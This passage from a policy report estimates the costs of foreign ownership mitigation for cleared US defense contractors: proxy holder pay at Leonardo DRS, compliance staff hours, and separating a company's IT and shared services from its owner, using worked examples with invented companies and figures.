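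### How much of the pay foreign ownership caused

The proxy holders and the other outside members of the DRS board received the same base pay. The proxy holders averaged more in total ($289,984, compared with $276,651) only because more of them were also paid to chair a committee or serve as lead director. A pay consultant compared DRS with similar listed companies before the board approved the 2025 rates. DRS therefore appears to pay the market rate for a director of a listed company and nothing extra for voting Leonardo's shares.

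The incremental cost depends on who would have filled the five seats at DRS without its mitigation agreement. If they would have gone to independent directors on the same pay, the agreement adds nothing to base pay. The extra cost would then be $20,000 for chairing the government security committee, which exists only because of the agreement, and perhaps the lead director's $40,000. The agreement required a lead director in 2025 because the chair was not a proxy holder, but many listed companies in a similar position appoint one without such a requirement.

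Leonardo might instead have filled the seats with its own executives. Nasdaq does not require a company with a controlling shareholder to have a majority of independent directors, although it still requires an independent audit committee. Executives of a parent company often receive no extra pay for sitting on a subsidiary's board. If Leonardo's executives had served without extra pay, the proxy holders' entire pay would be an additional cost.

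| Who would otherwise fill the five seats | Incremental cost in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Five independent directors on the same pay | $20,000 to $60,000 |
| Two independent directors and three unpaid Leonardo executives | About $830,000 to $870,000 |
| Five unpaid Leonardo executives | $1,449,920 |

The middle row is a guess. The true figure is probably well above $60,000, because a majority owner would normally want several seats on the board of a company with billions of dollars in sales.

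Without mitigation, a wholly owned subsidiary like Larkmoor would have an unpaid board of managers, so everything it pays its outside directors is an added cost, even if each of them receives much less than a DRS director.

### What smaller and unlisted companies pay

GAO's *Defense Industrial Security*, which examined 14 foreign-owned contractors, found that trustees, proxy holders and outside directors received between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. This evidence is old, as the report was published in February 1996. Six of the contractors had SSAs, five had proxy agreements and one had a voting trust. Another was moving from an SSA to a proxy agreement, and the last had a one-off arrangement.

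GAO grouped all three roles together as "trustees", so the range doesn't show whether proxy holders earned more than outside directors, or what the voting trust paid. GAO did report individual stipends for two proxy holders, $50,000 and $22,000. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, those stipends come to roughly $105,000 and $46,000 in 2025 dollars, and the full range to roughly $3,000 to $160,000.

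The job has also grown. The Defense Security Service wrote in 2018 that attending quarterly board meetings was the minimum, and it wanted directors to visit sites, talk to security staff, help manage the risk of insider threats and advise managers between meetings. It also concluded that these boards were generally more complex and demanding than ordinary ones. A company that adjusted a 1990s stipend only for inflation might struggle to recruit someone willing to do this work.

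Ordinary private companies provide a more recent comparison. A survey in the magazine Private Company Director (2025) found median annual retainers of $25,000 to $65,000, depending on company revenue, and a median fee of $2,500 per meeting. A director who received both and attended four meetings would earn $35,000 to $75,000 a year. This may be a little high for a typical private board, since some companies pay only a retainer or only meeting fees, but too low for a board with security duties.

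| Group | Period | Pay per person per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo DRS proxy holders | 2025 | $269,984 to $329,984 | Cash, stock and payments to chairs |
| Trustees, proxy holders and outside directors in GAO's review | 1992–1995 | $1,500 to $75,000 | Annual pay |
| First proxy holder in GAO's review | 1992–1995 | $50,000 | Stipend only |
| Second proxy holder in GAO's review | 1992–1995 | $22,000 | Stipend only |
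| Directors of ordinary private companies, from Private Company Director | 2025 | $35,000 to $75,000 | Median retainer plus four meeting fees |

Larkmoor would spend $105,000 to $225,000 a year if it paid its three outside directors at the private-company rates. The $200,000 invented for directors' pay and expenses in its accounts falls within that range. DRS pays much more per person, largely because it is a big listed company. Each DRS director receives roughly half or more of their pay in stock, which is common at listed companies but much less so at private ones.

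Recent figures from companies under SSAs would improve this estimate, but none appear to be public. A wholly owned subsidiary doesn't have to publish its directors' pay, and its parent has no reason to list a few modest fees separately in its annual report.

### Finding and insuring directors

There is no official register of people willing to serve. Holland & Knight says it keeps a list of interested candidates and may recommend some to clients, so a company may get names as part of legal work it is already paying for. DRS's nominating committee may also hire search firms. Companies don't appear to publish what they spend on these searches, and a company that finds a candidate through its own contacts may pay only for staff time.

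If Larkmoor paid a recruiter $50,000 (an invented figure) to find a director who stayed for five years, this set-up cost would average $10,000 a year. If the director left after one year, Larkmoor might have to pay for another search, plus the new director's clearance paperwork and training. DRS's 2025 agreement reduces this burden a little by letting a proxy holder serve another term without new approval from DCSA, provided there has been no break in service.

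The agreement also requires DRS and its shareholder to indemnify the proxy holders against claims arising from their service, within the limits of the company's certificate of incorporation. A proxy holder can seek the full amount from either of them, and they must advance legal fees while a case is under way. The earlier version of the agreement excluded gross negligence and willful misconduct from the indemnity, and split advanced fees equally between DRS and the shareholder.

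The current agreement allows the company or its shareholder to buy insurance for these claims but doesn't require it. A listed company would normally insure its directors anyway, so the extra premium may be small. Larkmoor might have to buy a new policy or extend Brattvik's. The indemnity costs nothing in a year without claims, but one serious lawsuit could cost more than several years of directors' fees.

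### The cost of a director the owner cannot remove

Shareholders can normally dismiss a director they dislike, but a foreign owner under mitigation usually can't. This restriction dates back to at least 1990, when GAO testified that a foreign parent could remove proxy holders and trustees only for gross negligence or willful misconduct.

DRS's agreement keeps that rule and requires 20 days' notice to DCSA before such a removal. The shareholder may also ask to remove a proxy holder for violating the agreement, including by failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests, but DCSA decides. The owner can't reduce a proxy holder's pay either, so a bad appointment can be expensive. Base pay over a DRS proxy holder's three-year term is about $810,000.

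An owner with good reason to remove a director may still hesitate. In *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*, the lawyers Brower and Capito (2025) warned that a director who objects to being removed may complain to the government that the parent is trying to gain improper control. Even a false complaint could damage the parent's relationship with its regulator. Brower and Capito advised owners to choose carefully at the start, and to look for directors who understand the economics of the business. A poor director may cost the owner more through bad management than in pay, and those losses won't be recorded as directors' pay.

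Some companies also have to keep paying directors they no longer need. If a company stops doing classified work, or an American buyer acquires it, the shareholders still need DCSA's approval before they dismiss the outside directors or proxy holders. Tzinova said approval can take close to a year. For Larkmoor, another year of three directors at the private-company rates would cost $105,000 to $225,000. The wording of an agreement may help avoid this delay. For example, DRS's agreement ends automatically if Leonardo sells the business to a company Leonardo doesn't control.

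### Does pay from the company weaken independence?

These directors are supposed to protect the government's secrets from the foreign owner, yet the owner nominates them and approves their pay, and its subsidiary pays them. Critics could reasonably doubt that the directors would challenge the owner.

GAO's 1996 report provides some support for that doubt. One proxy holder was also the company's part-time chief executive and received about $272,000 a year for the two roles, far more than the $50,000 stipend. The two roles together took an average of eight days a month. At the same company, the proxy holders refused to let government investigators interview employees without company supervision, citing their duty to the company. A senior Pentagon official found that this breached the company's security agreement. At another company, the chief proxy holder owned a consulting firm that had a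 contract with the company.

Directors at most of the 14 companies did little to check that the owner followed the rules, and they seemed actively involved in both management and security at only two. GAO did not compare pay with performance, so this doesn't show that money was the reason. Low pay could also be a problem. A director who gets $1,500 a year can upset the owner without risking much income, but has little reason to spend weeks checking records of foreign visits.

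GAO's main concern was the money directors earned on top of their stipends. It recommended that directors certify every year that they held no other position with the company or its owner. It also wanted directors to control the security officer's pay, so that the company couldn't use that pay as leverage. It did not suggest that anyone other than the company pay the directors. The Pentagon broadly agreed with GAO's aims but preferred to rely on education and encouragement. GAO replied that some directors had already rejected such encouragement.

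Current agreements partly answer the objection, because an owner that can't cut a director's pay or dismiss the director at will has little power to punish a decision it dislikes. DCSA also sees the terms at DRS. In 2018 the Defense Security Service wrote that it would withdraw its approval of directors who failed in their security duties if national security required it.

The owner can still offer rewards. Leonardo's US holding company decides whether to reappoint a DRS proxy holder, and DCSA no longer has to approve the reappointment. Another three-year term is worth about $810,000 at current rates. The shareholder also approves pay, so it could have a say in raises. If a director's raise depends on business targets, as Holland & Knight described, they may be tempted to put sales ahead of security.

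Stock awards give DRS's directors a financial reason to prevent serious violations of the proxy agreement, but perhaps less reason to insist on costly precautions against unlikely ones. DRS expects the directors to build up a holding worth five times their cash retainer, or $550,000, which ties their wealth to the company's profits. If DRS breached the agreement, it could lose its classified contracts, and its share price would probably fall.

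The government could remove the conflict over pay by paying the directors itself. With about 525 seats at $35,000 to $75,000 each, this would cost roughly $18 million to $39 million a year, or between a ninth and a quarter of what DCSA spent on its whole industrial security mission in fiscal year 2025. The government could instead require DCSA's approval for every reappointment and pay increase. This would be cheaper because the company and its owner would still pay the directors, but it would add work for DCSA and might delay appointments.

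## The government security committee and the compliance staff

A company under any mitigation instrument stricter than a board resolution needs a government security committee, and staff to carry out its decisions. The extra staff work might cost $90,000 to $200,000 a year at a 100-person company like Larkmoor, and about $1.5 million a year at a company with 5,000 employees. Companies don't appear to publish what they spend on this work, so both estimates are based on assumed hours and an official wage rate. They exclude the outside directors' time, which the directors' fees already cover.

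### Who sits on the committee

Under the eCFR manual, the committee normally consists of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, plus any directors who are cleared officers of the company. Brattvik's representatives on Larkmoor's board therefore can't join. The members must make sure the company follows the law and its own security procedures, and someone promptly investigates and reports any violation.

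DCSA can approve a different membership. The committee at Leonardo DRS has nine members: the five proxy holders, the chief executive, the general counsel, the corporate facility security officer and the technology control officer. The last three don't sit on the company's board. The committee met four times in 2025, while the full board and its other three committees met a combined 24 times. The committee's meetings are therefore a small part of the board's work, and most of the cost comes from what the staff do between meetings.

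Management selects the security officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. The officer answers to the senior manager on daily matters and to the committee on security, according to *How FOCI Boards Work*, a guide by ISI, a company that sells security services to defense contractors.

### One year of the committee's work

Suppose Larkmoor's special security agreement (SSA) takes effect on January 1. The manual requires a yearly report and a yearly meeting with DCSA but doesn't specify how often the committee must meet. DCSA's template, *Proxy Agreement With Respect to Capital Stock*, requires quarterly meetings, and the agency's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* expects outside directors to attend quarterly meetings. Koleff describes similar committees, staff roles and visit rules under SSAs and proxy agreements, so the template is a reasonable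 guide to Larkmoor's year, though Larkmoor's SSA could differ in detail.

In January, DCSA briefs the committee members, the security officer and the technology control officer on their duties. Each member signs a certificate accepting responsibility for the agreement, and signs another at every annual meeting. The committee chooses a chair from the outside directors, and the chair names a secretary to keep the minutes and records for DCSA to inspect.

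In March, the committee holds its first quarterly meeting and reviews the record of visits between Larkmoor and Brattvik. If a Brattvik engineer wants to discuss a sonar display, the Larkmoor employee hosting the meeting must send the security officer a written request explaining the meeting's purpose. Under the template, an outside director then has six days to approve or reject it. Every visit needs its own request, even a meeting at a trade show. Koleff's company requires seven days' notice, asks why a call or video meeting would not do, and expects a report afterward. It also requires requests for phone calls.

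By June, Larkmoor wants to use the same accounting firm as Brattvik. Under the template, a majority of the committee can approve this, but Larkmoor must tell DCSA within ten days. Larkmoor needs DCSA's approval before it can borrow a Brattvik employee. The committee also votes on joint research or sales contracts with Brattvik, and Brattvik can't recruit Larkmoor's staff without the committee's consent.

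Cleared employees need security refresher training every 12 months no matter who owns the company, so only the part about dealing with Brattvik is an added cost. DCSA provides an online course for outside directors and proxy holders. ISI also recommends hiring independent lawyers to train the whole board, which would add a fee.

In September, a Larkmoor employee emails an export-controlled file to Brattvik without permission. The company must report this promptly to DCSA, and the committee must make sure someone investigates. Serious incidents seem to be fairly rare. GAO counted 815 security violations open at some point during fiscal year 2025 across more than 12,500 cleared facilities, about one for every 15 facilities. Most involved classified information turning up on an unclassified system. The count covers all cleared contractors, and it probably misses many breaches of mitigation agreements,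 such as an unapproved visit where nobody discussed anything classified.

After a full year, the committee's chair sends DCSA a report on how the company has carried out the agreement, including every violation and what the company did about it. The template asks for much more, and requires the chief executive to submit the report jointly with the chair. It must include:

- confirmation that someone has reviewed the records of visits and communications with the owner's group
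- a dated list of any classified or export-controlled information sent to the group, with the legal authority for each transfer
- the company's classified contracts and the share of income from each
- its foreign owners, foreign creditors and main foreign sources of income

DCSA then meets with the committee, the security officer, the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the owner to discuss whether the agreement is working.

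A proxy agreement based on the template adds a yearly audit of the company's accounts by an independent auditor whom the proxy holders appoint. A listed company like DRS needs an audit anyway, but a private subsidiary might otherwise have relied on its parent's auditors, and the whole fee would then be an added cost.

### Which posts exist because of the foreign owner

Larkmoor would need its senior management official, facility security officer and insider threat official even under an American owner. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* also requires an information system security manager at any company that processes classified information on its own systems, and allows one employee to hold several of these posts. Every cleared company must also inspect its own security program at least once a year, write a formal report and certify the result to DCSA.

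DCSA's agreements create the post of technology control officer, which the manual's section on foreign ownership doesn't mention. The agreements make the officer responsible for preventing unauthorized exports and for advising the committee on them. Larkmoor would need someone to manage export licenses for its sonar software anyway, so only part of the officer's time is an added cost.

| Role | Needed under an American owner? | What foreign ownership adds |
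|---|---|---|
| Senior management official | Yes | Time spent on the annual report and the DCSA meeting |
| Facility security officer | Yes | Advising the committee, processing visit requests and checking daily compliance |
| Insider threat official | Yes | Probably little |
| Information system security manager | Only with classified systems on site | Some work on separating networks |
| Technology control officer | Partly, for export compliance | Advising the committee and checking transfers to the owner |
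| Staff who review visits and messages | No | The whole cost |

Some of the work falls on people without security job titles. In the group that Koleff describes, where a US parent company provides services to its subsidiaries, a representative in each department records the services and reports on them every month. Coordinators on both sides also meet monthly and send a quarterly report to both companies' security committees. A count of security posts would miss most of these hours.

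A smaller company can give several of these posts to one person. Koleff is director of security, facility security officer and principal adviser to the security committee. ISI's *NISPOM Compliance When Your FSO Wears Multiple Hats* warns that giving the security officer's duties to someone with another job creates risks for compliance and for the business, though ISI sells help with this work and so has an interest in making that case. CODSIA also reported that many small engineering, architecture and consulting firms lack industrial security and compliance staff.

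Foreign ownership can also lead to more government security reviews. According to GAO, the Pentagon's baseline is to review facilities every 12 months if they hold classified material or are under FOCI mitigation, and every 18 months otherwise. Mitigation would therefore raise the number of reviews from two to three every three years for a company that holds no classified material on site, but would not change it for a company that does.

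### Pricing the extra work at two companies

The Pentagon's rate of $66.23 an hour, from the May 2026 proposal in the Federal Register, is for an experienced mid-grade federal employee (grade 12, step 5). The rate is pay plus 36.25% for overhead. Pay alone is about $48.61 an hour, or $101,000 for a year of 2,080 paid hours. With overhead, a full-time post costs about $138,000 a year.

The table applies this rate to Larkmoor and to Tarnbrook, an invented electronics company with 5,000 employees at 20 sites. Both have an SSA, so the comparison shows the effect of size alone. Ten of Tarnbrook's sites hold classified material, and Larkmoor holds none. All the hours are assumptions and cover only work that each company would not do under an American owner.

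| Extra work in a year | Larkmoor: assumption | Larkmoor: hours | Tarnbrook: assumption | Tarnbrook: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly committee meetings | 40 staff hours each | 160 | 100 staff hours each | 400 |
| Annual report and DCSA meeting | Three weeks' work | 120 | Ten weeks' work | 400 |
| Updating plans and checking shared services | 10 hours a month | 120 | One full-time post | 2,080 |
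| Visit and call requests | 150 at 2 hours each | 300 | 3,000 at 2 hours each | 6,000 |
| Reviewing messages to and from the owner | 4 hours a week | 208 | 80 hours a week | 4,160 |
| Technology control beyond ordinary export compliance | 5 hours a week | 260 | Two full-time posts | 4,160 |
| Training on the agreement | 1 hour per employee, 20 to prepare | 120 | 1 hour per employee, 200 to prepare | 5,200 |
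| Investigating and reporting incidents | One week's work | 40 | Ten weeks' work | 400 |
| More frequent DCSA reviews | A third of a 60-hour review | 20 | The same at ten sites | 200 |
| **Total hours** | | **1,348** | | **23,000** |
| **Cost at $66.23 an hour** | | **$89,278** | | **$1,523,290** |

Larkmoor's extra work adds up to about two-thirds of a full-time post. Larkmoor could divide the work among existing staff, or hire a technology control officer who also handles visits and messages. The hire would cost $138,000, and the officer would have some time left for other work.

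The cost would be higher if Larkmoor's engineers worked closely with Brattvik's. With 600 visit and call requests a year and 20 hours of message review a week, the total would rise to 3,080 hours, or about $204,000. This is close to the $200,000 of incremental staff costs in Larkmoor's invented accounts, so that figure better suits a company in frequent contact with its owner.

At Tarnbrook, employees spend 5,000 of the 23,000 hours in training. The remaining 18,000 hours are equivalent to nearly nine full-time posts. The total cost is about $305 per employee, compared with $893 at Larkmoor.

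The larger company spends less per employee partly because the committee's work hardly grows with company size. Tarnbrook has 50 times as many employees as Larkmoor, but each holds four committee meetings, writes one annual report and has one annual meeting with DCSA. These tasks take up 21% of Larkmoor's extra hours and less than 4% of Tarnbrook's. Training hours grow almost in proportion to the number of employees.

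The compliance work for visits and messages depends on how much a company deals with its owner, which may have little to do with the company's size. This work accounts for 44% of Tarnbrook's hours. If Tarnbrook had only as much contact with its owner as Larkmoor has with Brattvik in the table, its total would fall to 13,348 hours, or about $884,000. A foreign industrial group that wants to share engineering work should therefore expect a much larger compliance bill than an investor that only wants dividends and financial reports.

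The wage rate may be too low. CODSIA doubted that it was realistic even for the Pentagon's short checks before each bid, because certifying ownership information can require lawyers and executives. A chief executive costs far more than $66 an hour, and a security director responsible for 20 sites might too. Private companies may also have higher overhead. If overhead added 100% to hourly pay instead of 36.25%, the total would be about $131,000 at Larkmoor and $2.2 million at Tarnbrook.

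### What happens when a company does too little

According to GAO, DCSA had 1,032 open vulnerabilities on record in September 2025. These are weaknesses in contractors' security programs that someone could exploit to reach classified information.

| Type of weakness | Open cases | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Security procedures | 231 | 22.4% |
| Training and briefings | 204 | 19.8% |
| Deciding who may have access to classified information | 162 | 15.7% |
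| Reporting to the government | 137 | 13.3% |
| Information system security | 111 | 10.8% |
| All other types | 187 | 18.1% |

The first four types make up 71% of the total. They mostly involve work such as running training sessions, keeping access records and filing reports on time, which takes staff hours more than expensive equipment. GAO didn't say how many of the cases were due to understaffing, and its figures cover all cleared contractors. Still, the figures suggest that a company needs a security officer with enough time for the job to meet even the basic requirements.

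Poor compliance also creates more work. DCSA rates each company after a security review, from superior down to unsatisfactory. A company rated marginal, the second-lowest grade, faces another review within 120 days, and one rated unsatisfactory within 30 days. After a serious breach, DCSA's template agreement allows the government to revoke the company's clearance and make it pay for transferring its classified contracts to a competitor.

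But DCSA may not notice for some time that a company is understaffed. It carried out only about a third of the reviews it was supposed to do in fiscal year 2023, and its 2024 guidance listed facilities with foreign owners that had gone more than 18 months without a review among its main risks. It completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal year 2025, up from 3,618 two years earlier. Officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. Some companies may therefore be spending less on compliance staff than their agreements require, in which case a survey of their budgets would understate the cost of full compliance.

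## The cost of keeping technology, networks and services apart from the owner

Most subsidiaries get their email, payroll and accounting systems from their parent company. A foreign-owned company with classified contracts usually can't do this without DCSA's approval, so it has to buy some of these systems itself. A 100-person company that had always relied on its parent might pay about $165,000 a year more for support services. The one-time cost of moving onto its own systems could exceed five years of its outside directors' pay. Both are rough estimates that apply percentages from ordinary corporate break-ups to invented budgets, because the official guides and law firms' notes cited here describe the costs of separation without giving amounts.

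Under every instrument stricter than a board resolution, DCSA requires the company to set out the separation in a technology control plan, an electronic communications plan and a procedure for visits. The company also needs an affiliated operations plan if it wants to share services or staff with its affiliates (the owner and the other companies in the owner's group), and a facilities location plan if its facilities are near theirs. Conference slides from 2023 published by NDIA, a defense industry association, indicate that the communications and affiliated operations plans can apply at any level of foreign ownership, so a company with only a minority foreign investor may have to write them too.

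### The technology control plan

The Defense Security Service's *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)* suggests keeping foreign staff and visitors away from protected technology with escorts, badges that identify foreign nationals and, if necessary, separate work areas. Foreign staff and visitors sign a non-disclosure statement and attend a briefing on what they may see. Their supervisors have to know the export rules.

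Larkmoor, the invented sonar company, would need to buy badges and perhaps some locks and partitions, and pay for the hours employees spend escorting visitors. An American-owned company with foreign engineers would need many of the same controls to comply with export law, so only the controls aimed at Brattvik's people count toward the incremental cost.

The proxy agreement that Leonardo DRS drew up before its stock market listing adds a more visible expense, an independent audit of the company's compliance with export law. The audit is required in the first year and every second year after that, and DCSA receives the report. A five-year agreement would therefore include three audits. If each cost $40,000 (an invented figure), the company would pay an average of $24,000 a year.

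### The electronic communications plan

The electronic communications plan covers email, phone calls, video meetings and faxes between the company and its affiliates. The government security committee must show that these communications don't disclose protected information without authorization, and that the owner doesn't use them to steer the company in ways that could harm classified work. The company must submit the plan within 45 days of signing its mitigation agreement, and missing the deadline can put the company's clearance at risk.

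The network is probably the largest purchase. According to a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *Considerations for FOCI-Mitigated Companies* (2015), the Defense Security Service generally prohibited standard IT connections between a company under mitigation and its parent or affiliates. The company therefore needs its own email accounts and file storage, and people to run them.

In its 2016 guide *Navigating the Affiliated Operations Plan*, the Defense Security Service advised companies preparing for a security review to check who had administrator rights and who employed them, where the servers and backups were, who ran the help desk, and whether any support staff were not US citizens. A company that depended on its parent's global IT department would have trouble giving acceptable answers. It could use the same phone or internet provider as its parent, but the agency also wanted to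 know whether they had separate contracts.

The company has some control over the cost. The Defense Security Service's *Electronic Communications*, an older guidance page, says that the agency had no accreditation program for computers used for unclassified work and left the final choice of components to the company. Inspectors sampled message records, interviewed staff and sometimes watched the system in use. Two companies could therefore satisfy the inspectors with very different budgets.

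### The affiliated operations plan

Companies use the affiliated operations plan to ask for permission to share services with their owner. The plan covers services that either side provides to the other, shared employees, commercial deals between them, and outside suppliers that both use, even for health insurance.

In its guide, the Defense Security Service used payroll software to illustrate the risk. An affiliate offers its software to the cleared company for less than the market price. The company saves money, but the affiliate could later threaten to withdraw the software, which would force the company to buy a more expensive replacement. Because the saving gives the affiliate leverage, the government may worry most about the services that an owner can provide most cheaply.

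The agency's concerns differ by type of service:

- **Human resources.** An affiliate may advertise the company's vacancies, but the agency wants to know whether it also screens the applicants. The company must keep all decisions about its staff, and should hide who holds a clearance and what they work on.
- **Finance.** The owner is entitled to regular financial information. The company must control its own books, and the agency examines any shared bank account, including whether an affiliate can withdraw money.
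- **Internal audit.** The agency sets a higher bar here because auditors see so much. The company may need its own auditors or an outside firm, although the owner's experts can help decide what the audit covers.
- **Legal advice.** Even an informal opinion from the owner's lawyers needs approval. One of the suggested safeguards is to hire a general counsel, which for a small company could mean a new salary.
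- **Shared staff.** Even after the agency approves a shared accountant, the company may have to control where that person sits.

For each service, the company describes who provides it, who pays, what information changes hands, what the risks are and how the committee will check it. The company must also estimate what it would cost to do the work itself. DCSA therefore probably holds the best evidence of what separation costs, in the plans companies have submitted since the agency introduced the template in 2013.

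Drafting usually takes two or three rounds. DCSA's field and regional offices, lawyers and senior leaders then review the plan, and any of them can raise new objections. DCSA refuses a shared service if, for example, it would give an affiliate access to government customers' data, or if the company would no longer look like a separate business to its own employees. A company under a proxy agreement can share less, because DCSA must find that the company doesn't depend on its affiliates and can support itself financially.

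Mondaq's *For Companies Operating Under Approved FOCI Mitigation Plans, A Shared Services Plan*, a lawyers' note from about 2014, said officials treated unapproved sharing as a "red flag" that could keep a company's security rating from rising above satisfactory. It also warned that losing a shared service could cause "significant costs".

### The facilities location plan

A company must get DCSA's approval of a facilities location plan before it can share a building or campus with an affiliate or occupy an adjoining building. DCSA alone decides when two companies are too close together.

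The Defense Security Service's *Facilities Location Plan Template* (2012) requires floor plans that show who occupies each area, including shared parking lots, cafeterias and gyms. The cleared company must have its own "sovereign space" and control every entrance to it. The company and its affiliates must also sign a statement accepting that the agency may order them to separate after serious or repeated violations.

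A company that stays in its parent's building pays for walls, locks and badge readers, and may have to move later. If it moves at the start, it pays for the move and any difference in rent. The rest of the rent isn't an added cost, because the company would have needed an office under any owner.

The Leonardo DRS agreement is somewhat more lenient. It bars DCSA from basing its decision solely on physical distance and allows it to approve neighboring sites. The parties expect DCSA to focus on whether the distance would make the security measures harder to follow.

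### Visits

Larkmoor's compliance budget already includes the staff hours it spends on visit requests, but those hours depend partly on what the company negotiates. Many agreements required seven days' notice, but DCSA now lets the government security committee choose the notice period.

The Leonardo DRS proxy agreement includes a category of routine visits, although DCSA's public guide says that "routine business visits", which get simpler treatment under an SSA, do not exist under proxy agreements. The security officer can give blanket approval for up to 180 days for routine commercial visits that involve no classified information. These include meetings about budgets, supplier quotations and approved shared services. If DRS's security rating falls below satisfactory, a proxy holder must approve these visits instead.

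Such a clause could save a large company a lot of work. Tarnbrook, the invented 5,000-person electronics company, handles 3,000 visit and call requests a year, each taking two hours. If blanket approvals removed half of those requests, Tarnbrook would save almost 3,000 hours a year, worth nearly $200,000 at the Pentagon's wage rate of $66.23 an hour. Larkmoor, with 150 requests a year, would save a little under $10,000.

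### A subsidiary that ran on its parent's systems

Suppose Brattvik also founded Ostrell Imaging, an invented American company with 100 employees and sales of $20 million. Ostrell has always used Brattvik's email, payroll and accounting software, and it rents part of Brattvik's US office. It now wins its first classified contract and signs an SSA.

| What Brattvik provided | What may stay shared, with approval | What Ostrell needs of its own |
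|---|---|---|
| Email and network | Limited connections with extra security | Email accounts, file storage and administrators |
| Payroll | Brattvik's software or payroll provider | Control over pay, and a way to conceal who is cleared |
| Accounting software | In some cases, Brattvik's group-wide system | Control of its books and of what it reports |
| Office space | The building, parking lot and cafeteria | A separate area with its own access controls |

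Ostrell will almost certainly have to buy its own email and network, but it can negotiate over sharing other systems with its owner. Many international groups run their accounts, purchasing and staff records on one enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. Arnold & Porter reported that the Defense Security Service had let some companies under mitigation use their group's ERP system with additional security measures. Ostrell would have to pay for those measures, which would reduce the saving from sharing the system.

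Corporate carve-outs, in which a group sells or spins off one of its businesses, give a rough idea of what separation costs. The consultancy Roland Berger found that the separated business's recurring costs rise by about 11% on average, compared with its former share of the group's costs. The increase is 19.8% for IT, 15.6% for finance and accounting, and 12.7% for human resources.

The next table applies those rates to Ostrell. The amounts it used to pay Brattvik are invented.

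| Service | Paid to Brattvik per year | Cost of buying it alone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT, including email and accounting software | $500,000 | $599,000 | $99,000 |
| Finance and accounting | $300,000 | $346,800 | $46,800 |
| Human resources and payroll | $150,000 | $169,050 | $19,050 |
| Total | $950,000 | $1,114,850 | $164,850 |

Ostrell's new services cost more than $1.1 million a year, but they raise its annual spending by only about $165,000 because it no longer pays Brattvik. If DCSA let Ostrell keep sharing finance and human resources, the increase would fall to $99,000.

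A carve-out is an imperfect comparison because a business that leaves its group must eventually replace everything, whereas Ostrell may keep some shared services. But an ordinary carved-out business doesn't have to monitor its messages to its former parent or satisfy security inspectors. Ostrell is also small and might get worse prices than the companies that hire consultants to manage a carve-out.

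Ostrell also has to pay for the move itself. Roland Berger put the one-off costs of a carve-out at up to about 15% of the new company's revenue, roughly half of it for the separation work and the rest for items such as advisers. For Ostrell, 15% would be $3 million, or $600,000 a year over the five-year life of its SSA. This is a ceiling, and Ostrell should pay less because it isn't changing owners. Five years may also be too short a period to spread the cost over, since Ostrell won't have to move its email again when it renews the agreement.

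Brower and Capito think it is almost always better for a company to negotiate a tailored affiliated operations plan at the start than to quickly sign something close to the government's template and ask for changes later. As lawyers who do this work, they have an interest in recommending it, but the figures above support them here. Ostrell would save $65,850 a year if DCSA let it keep finance and human resources shared, so even $100,000 in legal fees would pay for themselves in about 18 months.

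### Duplicated spending and lost synergy

Ostrell's extra $165,000 is a direct cost. Larkmoor's costs are harder to classify because it was independent before Brattvik bought it, so it already had its own email, payroll and offices. It can keep using them when it signs its SSA, and those bills don't rise.

Larkmoor's incremental cost depends on what an American owner would have done. If an American group would have moved Larkmoor onto the group's own cheaper systems, the lost savings are a cost of mitigation, but if it would have left Larkmoor alone, there is no such cost. The $150,000 for separation measures in Larkmoor's invented accounts assumes an owner that would have shared its systems. Without that assumption, most of the amount would disappear.

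*Don't Let Carve-Out Costs Compromise Value Creation*, by the management consultancy BCG, similarly says that separation costs in ordinary carve-outs depend on how entangled the two businesses are. A foreign group that buys an independent contractor should therefore expect to pay much less for separation than one whose existing subsidiary starts doing classified work.

The owner may lose money too. Brattvik no longer receives $950,000 a year from Ostrell, but its own costs may not fall by as much, because it can only cut whole jobs and whole servers. If they fell by only $600,000, Brattvik would be $350,000 a year worse off. That loss belongs in the owner's accounts, not in the formula for the company's direct cost.

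Losing the benefits of working together is an indirect loss. Brattvik, for example, may have bought Larkmoor hoping that the two companies would design sonar together. Brower and Capito warn that limits on using affiliates' systems, technology and workforce can undermine the reason for an investment, especially in the space industry, where companies often depend on specialized parts and knowledge from affiliates abroad.

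The restrictions allow some cooperation. Like Larkmoor's security committee, the proxy holders at Leonardo DRS can approve joint projects with the owner's group. When DRS uses an affiliate's technology in a classified contract, it must notify the contracting agency unless that agency has declined such notices. DRS also follows many of Leonardo's group policies and may send Leonardo budgets, forecasts and quarterly results. Leonardo can therefore still pursue joint projects, but it loses control over them and they move more slowly.

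An owner can reduce both kinds of loss by putting the classified work in a small subsidiary and leaving the commercial business outside the agreement. Fewer employees then need separate systems, and the commercial engineers can work with the parent under ordinary export rules. Brower and Capito suggest this structure but caution that it may work only if the subsidiary can largely support itself. A 20-person unit with its own network, accountants and directors could easily cost more to run than it saves.

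### What the Pentagon offers in return

The Pentagon can reasonably answer that the company gets access to classified contracts in return for this money, with no FOCI limits on that access if it accepts a proxy agreement. If Ostrell's classified work earned a profit of $400,000 a year (another invented figure), that would cover the $165,000 in recurring separation costs more than twice over, but it might not also cover a large one-off bill.

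Officials have also relaxed some of the rules. The 2013 template required the Defense Security Service to approve every kind of sharing in advance. By 2014, according to Mondaq, new agreements let the government security committee approve commercial arrangements and shared outside suppliers, with only notice to the agency. Companies with older agreements could ask for the same terms. The agency has since withdrawn a requirement to log phone calls, and companies can keep using service and office arrangements that it approved under earlier rules.

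The Leonardo DRS agreement also has terms that reduce duplication. DCSA approves general categories of shared services, so DRS doesn't necessarily need its permission for each new service within a category. DRS may hire the same auditor as Leonardo if the committee is satisfied with the safeguards, and DCSA is expected to view separate contracts with a shared supplier favorably. DRS is a large company with experienced lawyers, so a firm like Ostrell might not obtain the same terms.

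Companies also can't be sure that an approval will last. DCSA can make the committee reverse its approval of a supplier, and after serious violations it can end a shared service immediately. Ostrell would be wise to plan how to run its payroll within a few weeks of such an order, and that preparation costs money even if the order never comes. None of these guides or agreements shows how often DCSA refuses requests or withdraws approvals, so they show that DCSA can be flexible, but not how flexible it is with a typical company.

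### Whether separation costs more than the board

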